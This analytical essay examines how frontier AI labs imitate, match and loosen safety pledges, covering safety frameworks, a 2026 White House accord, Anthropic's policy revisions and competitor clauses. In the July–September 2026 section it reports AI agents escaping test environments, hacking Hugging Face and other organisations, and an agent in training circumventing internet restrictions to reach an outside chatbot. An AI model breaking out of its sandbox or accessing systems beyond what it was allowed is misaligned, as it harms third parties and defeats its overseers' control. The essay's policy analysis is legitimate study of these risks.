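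The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described a less calculating kind of copying in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which tries to explain why organisations in the same field grow so alike. An organisation that doesn't understand its own technology well, or has unclear goals, tends to model itself on others that look more legitimate or successful. Nobody knows how to run a safe AI lab, so a lab whose board asks for a safety policy can save itself trouble by starting from a respected competitor's. DiMaggio and Powell stressed that this copying can make organisations more alike without making them work any better.

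They also described pressure from governments and other organisations that a firm depends on. A government can tell every lab to do what one lab already does, and then even labs that share no customers or recruits with that lab will adopt the practice. The last mechanism they described was shared professional training, which leads people to carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. AI researchers often move between labs, and outside evaluators advise several labs at once, so this mechanism probably matters too, although it is hard to tell apart from ordinary imitation.

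These routes should produce different patterns of pledges. If labs are competing for an audience, the closest competitors of the first lab to pledge should match it quickly. If a government is pushing them, labs should make their pledges close to its deadlines and commit to the level it chose.

### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic based the structure of its original policy on the safety levels used in biology laboratories. As models became more dangerous, they would move up a level, and Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards for the next level were not ready.

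| Lab | First framework | Time after Anthropic's | What the first version promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | – | To pause training if safeguards were not ready for the next level |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 months | To release no model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and to stop developing any rated "critical" |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 months | To hold a model back, or add further protections, if it reached a warning level before safeguards were ready |
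| Meta | 3 February 2025 | About 17 months | To stop developing a model whose risk was "critical" and could not be reduced |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | About 17 months | To apply safeguards to future models, not to those already in development |

OpenAI's framework was a strong commitment. It covered persuasion as well as hacking, weapons and autonomous behaviour, and it had a clear rule for when development would stop. The evidence that Anthropic's pledge prompted it is weaker. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI said in October that it was writing a policy of this kind. The evaluation group now called METR, which had tested models for both companies, was also promoting such policies. OpenAI may have moved faster because Anthropic had gone first, but it would probably have published something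 anyway.

Governments played a larger part in what came next. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including all five labs in the table, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France the following February. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Meta published its own a week before the French summit, and xAI released a draft the day that summit opened. Rivalry with Anthropic might have persuaded Meta and xAI to publish at some point, but it can't explain why both published so close to the deadline.

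Anthropic may still have influenced Meta, mainly by giving governments an example to point to. By the time ministers met in Seoul, Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that a lab could tie thresholds to safeguards in a public document and carry on doing business. Governments can much more easily ask reluctant companies for something that two of their competitors have already done.

The later frameworks were weaker. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but left out the danger that people might lose control of a model, which Anthropic's had included. xAI promised to finish its draft within three months and took six. By 2025 nearly every major American lab had a framework of this general kind, but the level of commitment hadn't risen from one lab to the next. Anthropic loosened its own framework in February 2026.

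### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders see the spread of frameworks as an example of their "race to the top". Recruits are one part of how it works, but Amodei also expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and the public to oversee the industry better once it has read detailed analyses of the risks. He thinks all this works best for a leading company, because it "can pull others upward with more force". He accepts that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

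thezvi objects that Anthropic is then running two races at once and inducing its rivals to run both. If the "top" were safe enough, this might be worth it. He thinks it is woefully inadequate, in which case Anthropic is hurrying everyone towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in exchange for precautions that won't be sufficient. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can still lead a race to the top from second place. Amodei says only that this works "to some extent", so the disagreement is partly over how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back and how much slower its competitors would then go. Nobody has measured either.

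A simpler objection is that rivals can take a long time to match a pledge. In the 17 months before Meta published its framework, it released several generations of its Llama models for anyone to download, and a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Competitive pressure may make labs safer on average, but the public needs every lab that can build a dangerous model to take adequate precautions. Defenders can reply that Meta might have taken longer, or never published a framework, if Anthropic hadn't gone first. Anthropic also doesn't claim that competition is enough. When Amodei made his pledge on outside evaluators in September 2026, he asked governments to require other frontier companies to match it.

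Competition works quickly when customers can see the problem. In April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, users complained and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Users would be much less likely to notice that a lab's safety policy lacked a threshold for biological weapons.

### July to September 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.) Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in it on 21 July. Engadget's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents reportedly later hacked two more organisations, and that models from Anthropic and from Moonshot, a Chinese lab, also escaped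 their test environments. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, then began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks.

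Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. That same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, he ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, saying it would be "ill-advised" with so much happening in safety. He also said that OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he alluded to a pact he was making with other labs to slow down until safety work could catch up.

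Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He proposed that every frontier lab take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not anyone followed. The evaluators would check whether a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. ABC News describes them as having offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. (By mid-October METR's staff had access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.)

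Altman replied on X the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would bring in evaluators with the same kind of access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later qualified this, saying research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Only Altman is reported to have made the same pledge that day.

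Over the next three days, the labs offered different remedies. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require labs to embed outside evaluators. Musk proposed that the big American labs and a few Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had itself delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September.

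OpenAI then had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

### Matching or shared alarm

OpenAI was already moving towards a slowdown when Amodei published his essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman had raised the idea with his staff and discussed it with Fortune, and that his reply to the essay called pacing "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Google DeepMind had started even earlier. In July, Hassabis published an essay calling for an American-led standards body to test advanced models, similar to the one that oversees brokers. *What AI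 labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, and that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks well before September. Altman's agreement with Amodei on pacing in general is therefore not evidence that one lab's pledge led another to match it.

The pauses also look like reactions to incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after discovering that their own models had broken into other people's systems, and OpenAI paused again in September after another breach of its own. Anthropic announced its pause 13 days after OpenAI did, so it may have felt some pressure to show it was equally careful, but the break-ins by its own models were an obvious reason to pause anyway.

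Altman's promise on evaluators is the best evidence of matching, because he made it within hours of Amodei's and on the same terms. But Amodei may not have been the only source of the idea. Three days later, OpenAI was backing a bipartisan bill with similar requirements. Members of Congress rarely draft such a bill that quickly, so people in Washington had probably been discussing embedded evaluators already. Amodei seems to have affected the timing of OpenAI's promise, and perhaps whether OpenAI made it before a law required it.

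Private talks between the labs make the announcements harder to interpret. If Altman and Amodei were negotiating a pact in early September, each might have known roughly what the other was about to say. Their announcements would then be parts of an unfinished agreement, rather than independent reactions to the summer or one lab matching another. Amodei might also have published when he did to get ahead of a joint announcement. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

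Knowing which labs acted also does little to distinguish shared alarm from matching. OpenAI and Anthropic made the firmest promises, and both had disclosed serious incidents, as expected if shared alarm was the cause. But they are also the two leading labs and compete for the same researchers and business customers, so matching would produce the same result. Better evidence for matching would be a lab that had no incident of its own but adopted the full evaluator pledge to keep up in recruitment. Meta or xAI could have done this that week, but neither did.

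The two explanations can work together. A frightening incident makes trust more valuable to every lab at once, which in Spence's model pushes pledges up. The incident doesn't determine what the labs promise, but the first lab with a concrete proposal can settle that for the others. This fits September fairly well, since the break-ins explain why the labs wanted to promise something, and Amodei's essay explains why OpenAI promised evaluators with employee-like access.

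Anthropic did not match OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing. The delay was a less costly signal than the announcement suggested. Waiting keeps a company from raising money on the public market and postpones when staff and investors can easily sell their shares. But Ma notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, according to the New York Times, after SpaceX's shares had jumped on listing and then tumbled. By the end of September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead. Safety may still have strengthened Altman's reasons for waiting. Anthropic went ahead with its own plans, as Globes noted in September, and listed in November. If OpenAI's delay put any pressure on Anthropic to follow, the benefits of a listing outweighed it.

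### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign.

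The signatories agreed to four layers of control. A company that trains frontier models is to monitor their capabilities and alignment, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator are each to check that these controls work. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

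Both the summer's incidents and Amodei's proposal seem to have influenced the text. The clause on hacking seems to respond directly to the attack on Hugging Face. The clause on outside evaluators resembles the pledge that Anthropic and OpenAI had just made, and Amodei later said that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. If he is right about the influence, an idea that Anthropic had adopted on 12 September reached Meta and xAI in 17 days, whereas Meta had taken 17 months to publish a safety framework.

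The accord is much weaker than Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic had promised its evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, including to the training process. The accord requires only that an outsider assess whether a company's controls work, and sets no minimum for how much the outsider may see or for how long. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It omits Amodei's main demand, that labs slow the growth of their models' capabilities, which may help explain how Zuckerberg could sign two weeks after suggesting that the industry had no need to slow down.

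The accord added a requirement for a board committee and covered more companies than any pledge made earlier that month. But its terms on outside evaluation, which all six companies accepted, were looser than the ones two of the companies had already set themselves. We would expect this from DiMaggio and Powell's account of government pressure. A government can bring in reluctant companies, but it sets the terms at the level it prefers, and this government did not want a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

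Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. According to the text of the accord, it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later. Amodei and Zuckerberg both told reporters that the accord was a start, while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. If Sacks's view prevails in Washington, the other labs have little reason to match Anthropic's pledge.

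### Forest certification

Competing standards have risen in at least one other industry, forestry. After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Rio summit, environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). It sets rules for managing forests, has independent auditors inspect the forests, and lets owners who pass put its label on their wood. The American timber industry responded with its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which at first relied largely on companies' own reports. In 1999, European forest owners set up another scheme, now called PEFC.

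The SFI, an industry programme launched to compete with a stricter one, became stricter itself over the next decade or so. It brought in outside audits, separated its governance from the industry's trade association and introduced rules for tracing wood from the forest to the shop. Christine Overdevest, in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010), attributes these changes largely to public comparison. Campaigners compared the schemes and publicised where the industry's fell short, so its managers knew exactly what they had to fix. The managers also had commercial reasons to act, since the retailer Home Depot promised in 1999, after a long campaign by activists, to give preference to certified wood.

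The case that one organisation's standards caused a rival to tighten its own is stronger here than for the AI labs, because the SFI made changes on points where critics had compared it unfavourably with the FSC. The case that the changes will last is also stronger, since a scheme that dropped its audits would risk losing buyers who had written certification into their purchasing rules. The industry's scheme became stricter, but not stricter than the FSC, and environmental groups still consider its rules on matters such as clear-cutting much too lenient.

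AI labs lack most of what made forest certification work. A retailer could refuse unlabelled wood and buy from someone else, but business customers have no label to help them identify a careful lab, and only a handful of labs to choose from. Forest auditors also apply a written standard, so outsiders can compare the results. Under the White House accord, OpenAI and Meta can each choose an evaluator and agree on different tests, and nobody could then tell which had done better. The standards body that Hassabis proposed might fix this if it ran the same tests on every lab's models and published the results. But outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht. Somebody must have the power to make the company correct the problems they find.

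Forestry also shows that a certification scheme can gain acceptance without fully matching a stricter rival. For years LEED, a widely used American rating system for green buildings, gave credit for certified wood only if it had the FSC label. The timber industry lobbied against the rule, and in 2016 a pilot version of the credit also accepted SFI wood. The SFI had raised its standards a good deal by then, but it didn't have to meet the FSC's standards for its wood to qualify.

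## How competition weakens pledges already made

Like OpenAI's old promise to stop competing, a promise to pause training once models reach some threshold requires no sacrifice while the threshold is far off. It becomes a burden once models have improved and other labs would profit from the pause.

Let p be the chance that a lab will have to pause in the next two years, L what it would lose by pausing, and R what it would lose in trust by dropping the promise. On these considerations alone, the lab should keep the promise as long as

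p × L < R

In an invented example, p is 5%, L is 100 and R is 60. The promise has an expected cost of 5, which is less than R, so the lab keeps it. Three years later the models are close to the threshold and p is 50%. A lab without serious rivals would still keep its promise, because the expected cost would be 50. But if rivals have caught up, a pause would lose the lab customers to them as well as delay its own sales. L might then be 300, which raises the expected cost to 150, and the lab does better to drop the promise even if nobody there has become more careless.

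A lab rarely has to break its promise openly, because it wrote the promise and also judges when it applies. It can decide that a model falls just short of the policy's threshold, move the threshold, or publish a new version of the policy. A voluntary safety policy usually has no other party who could sue over a breach, as a customer could over a broken contract.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

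The best-documented case is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework Anthropic first published in September 2023. Anthropic used to describe it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. To use the exception, Anthropic would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the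 US government to act. Anthropic could therefore loosen its restrictions in response to a less careful rival 16 months before newspapers reported that it had dropped the promise.

Anthropic also changed a security standard shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it decided that AI Safety Level 3, the next set of protections in its policy, did not have to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Eight days later Anthropic announced that it had activated Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4. It explained that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. That may well be right, but the deadline seems to have mattered too. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the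 policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered insiders, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

### What the new policy says about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore loosened its promise because it expected competitors to undercut it, before any had done so.

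An appendix sets out what Anthropic will still do in response to competitors. Much of it depends on the term "highly capable". In version 3.0, this described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
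| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix leaves out the situation most people worry about, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Neither promise to delay applies once there is even one such competitor, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful.

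Some of Anthropic's other promises don't depend on what competitors do. It has promised to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

Press summaries got the main change right but lost some of the conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger, which overlooks the exception. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* reported that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to stop training without proper safeguards. That is true of the general commitment, but the company still promises to delay in the first two situations in the table. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety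 promise to pause dangerous AI development* said this was because everybody else was "blazing ahead". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said only that unilateral commitments made little sense *if* competitors were blazing ahead.

### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, states that the company might pause even where the appendix doesn't require it, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This is closer to cheap talk than to a commitment, because nobody could prove that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause. Anthropic called the changes in 3.1 mostly clarifications.

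Version 3.1 also redefined "highly capable". A model would qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price. The company would also treat the threshold as met if AI progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, and automation was a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the second test harder to meet by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research.

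Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI researchers restore the old pace. This would count as a doubling under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4. Anthropic's reason is that a steady pace gives little cause to expect the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to catch. That is sensible, but the promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, so making the threshold harder to meet also postpones when those promises could bind.

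Some revisions added checks to the policy. In late April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the number of staff who must see the full reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, but it also required itself to disclose publicly when it had redacted something.

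Anthropic remains the main judge of its own compliance. Its chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. If the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its own risks with its rivals', the board and the trust must also approve the risk report. This is a useful check on that justification, but both bodies are inside the company that would fall behind if they refused.

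Anthropic later held models back without a binding promise to do so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei had announced the pause in an essay on 30 November. It applied to the general release of new advanced models and was meant to let safety and security keep up. A weaker written pledge therefore doesn't have to mean less careful conduct. But in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the old policy had covered development as well as release. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build.

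### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Kaplan gave competition as the reason. He told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, Futurism reports. A week earlier, Amodei had acknowledged on a podcast that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

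Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, puts more emphasis on flaws in the policy's design. He says he had pushed for the change for about a year. In his view, the worst flaw was that the policy set goals nobody could reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People understood the policy to require Anthropic, at that point, to protect its models from hackers backed by foreign governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without stopping development, possibly for years.

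He thinks this also distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company had concluded that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have seriously damaged its business. He describes enormous pressure to find that the models were not yet that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but his insider account describes how a lab can be tempted to technically keep a promise by never admitting that its conditions have been met.

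Karnofsky doubts that a pause by one lab would have helped. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a lab can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic turned on its Level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A lab that paused in such a period might seem to be raising a false alarm, and he thinks some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

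Competition explains most of what Karnofsky presents mainly as a lesson about design. A lab could have met the security goals if it had been willing to stop for years, and he concedes that stopping might have been right if the lab could rely on the rest of the industry to do the same. Anthropic attributed the new approach to "a collective action problem".

The fear of falling behind later seems to have been enough for Anthropic to loosen its pledges. It blamed competitors in general, and by June it was ahead of OpenAI in sales. The case only partly fits the idea that competition erodes pledges, since we would then expect a lab to loosen them when a particular rival pulls ahead.

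The Pentagon was threatening Anthropic's contract the same week Anthropic loosened its rules on training, and Futurism hints that this was another motive for the change. But the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and loosening the training rules did nothing to meet the Pentagon's demands. Karnofsky also began his year of lobbying for the change long before the dispute became public.

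### Is an honest weak promise better than a strong one that won't hold?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came round to it. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and then invoke the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third because they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep a commitment it won't follow. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is partly why losing the promise worries them less than it worries others.

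They also list what was lost in the change. Under the old policy, a lab that released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. A lab that admits the danger in a risk report and justifies the release there won't face the same reaction. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding anything in return. And if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should be lobbying for it harder than it was.

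Other critics are angrier about trust. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees explaining that, whatever vague promises people thought the company had made about not advancing AI, this policy was an explicit commitment and outsiders should hold the company to it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as going back on earlier commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy at all, as quoted in the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. (A reader there asked where he had called it empty in advance.)

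Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for letting people think it had made a binding commitment. But he objects to treating every revision as dishonourable, because a lab that can't correct a bad promise may end up following it even when that reduces safety. He would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat it as permanent.

I find GovAI's argument convincing only if the old promise was worthless. Even a one-in-five chance that Anthropic would have stopped before training a catastrophically dangerous model is very valuable. The timing also made the promise easier to escape, because Anthropic revised the policy before any model had forced a decision and so accepted the loss of trust while the question was still fairly abstract. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a much worse message to other labs. Waiting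 would also have hurt Anthropic more, and the prospect of that greater harm gave the promise its force.

There is some early evidence for the new approach. Karnofsky expects a lab to work harder towards ambitious goals it can reach than towards ones it can't. In February Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, and it had been moderately confident of success. Meeting the goal shows little about whether the company would give up a commercial lead.

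### Competitor clauses at other labs

Like Anthropic, other companies made their safeguards depend on their rivals. In the GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 13 safety frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. The table shows the terms at that date for the five companies other than Anthropic.

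| Company | How a rival's model can matter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones | It must confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | It may lower security if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | It ties the change to a new understanding of the risk |
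| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" level only if the threat could not occur without that particular model | It is unclear how Meta applies the test |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download | The comparison is one part of a wider assessment |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | It doesn't say whether rival models count as tools |

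OpenAI sets by far the most demanding conditions. Google DeepMind went further in early 2025, when it said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it deleted that line in September.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use the comparison earlier, when deciding how dangerous a model is. This makes a loosened pledge harder to notice, because a company that never classifies its model as dangerous has no safeguard to withdraw. If two labs have equally dangerous models, Meta's test, taken literally, counts neither as critical, because neither is essential to an attack.

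The case for these clauses is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a terrorist can use another. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company would need to know how capable and how well protected its rival's model is, and labs struggle to assess even their own models. The attacker would also have to know about the weaker model and be able to switch to it easily. Some attackers might gain from using both models together. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both roughly doubles the danger. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

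### Three labs that follow the least careful

Suppose three labs test their models before release, A for 10 weeks, B for 6 and C for 2. Each promises to be exactly as careful as its least careful rival, and they revise their policies in turn.

| Revision | If A goes first | Weeks (A, B, C) | If C goes first | Weeks (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10, 6, 2 | – | 10, 6, 2 |
| 1 | A drops to 2 | 2, 6, 2 | C rises to 6 | 10, 6, 6 |
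| 2 | B drops to 2 | 2, 2, 2 | A drops to 6 | 6, 6, 6 |
| 3 | C stays at 2 | 2, 2, 2 | B stays at 6 | 6, 6, 6 |

The standard settles at 2 weeks of testing if the careful labs go first, and at 6 weeks if C goes first, because C's least careful rival is B. But C can avoid four extra weeks of testing by waiting for the others to shorten their testing, so 2 weeks is more likely.

Once all three labs promise the same number of weeks, an increase by one doesn't spread to the others. If A goes from 2 weeks to 12, B has no reason to follow because C is still at 2, and A comes back down at its next revision. A cut does spread unless the lab that made it reverses it before the others respond, so these promises ratchet downward even if nobody wants them to.

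The problem gets worse when labs underestimate each other's testing. Suppose all three start at 10 weeks and none means to be less careful than the others, but each sees one week less of its rivals' testing than they actually do. A cuts its testing to 9 weeks, B sees what looks like 8 and matches it, C sees what looks like 7 and matches that, and after ten revisions nobody is testing at all.

A condition like OpenAI's helps a little. If A and B each promise to test for a week longer than their least careful rival, and C tests for 2 weeks, A and B settle at 3. A fixed minimum helps more. If A promises never to test for less than 4 weeks, whatever anyone else does, it stops cutting at 4 weeks. Anthropic's promise to keep its existing protections works the same way, and a law could set a minimum for every lab.

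### Promises that labs did not keep

A lab can also leave a pledge in place and not do what it promised. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 allow a rough comparison, because every company signed the same eight. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies against a rubric, using only what each had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

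A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. The scores also come from a single point in time, so they can't show that companies had become less careful, let alone that competition was the cause. They show that a company could sign the commitments and then give the public almost no way to check whether it had kept them.

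OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its team on controlling superintelligent AI, to be used over four years. People familiar with the matter told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to that share. When Jan Leike resigned as the team's co-leader, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products.

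The amount was fixed, so the promise should have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew. If the company's computing power increased tenfold, the pledge would fall to 2% of the total. But OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips to serve ChatGPT's customers or train its next model, and competition made those uses more valuable.

According to Fortune's sources, the pledge's wording also never made clear whether OpenAI owed the team 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI could therefore refuse a request in any given month without plainly breaking its word. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept the pledge without knowing how much computing power it had in July 2023 and how much of that the team received.

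## Capability claims and danger warnings as signals

A lab deciding whether to loosen its safeguards needs to know how close its rivals are, and it learns much of this from their announcements, which they write mainly for other audiences. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The Financial Times reported the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

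### Who responds to a capability claim

An investor who thinks a lab is ahead will pay more for its shares, which helps the lab buy more computing power, and many researchers want to work with the best models. Every lab therefore has a reason to exaggerate how good its models are. Investors and recruits learn something from a lab's claim only if a lab that exaggerates is likely to get caught.

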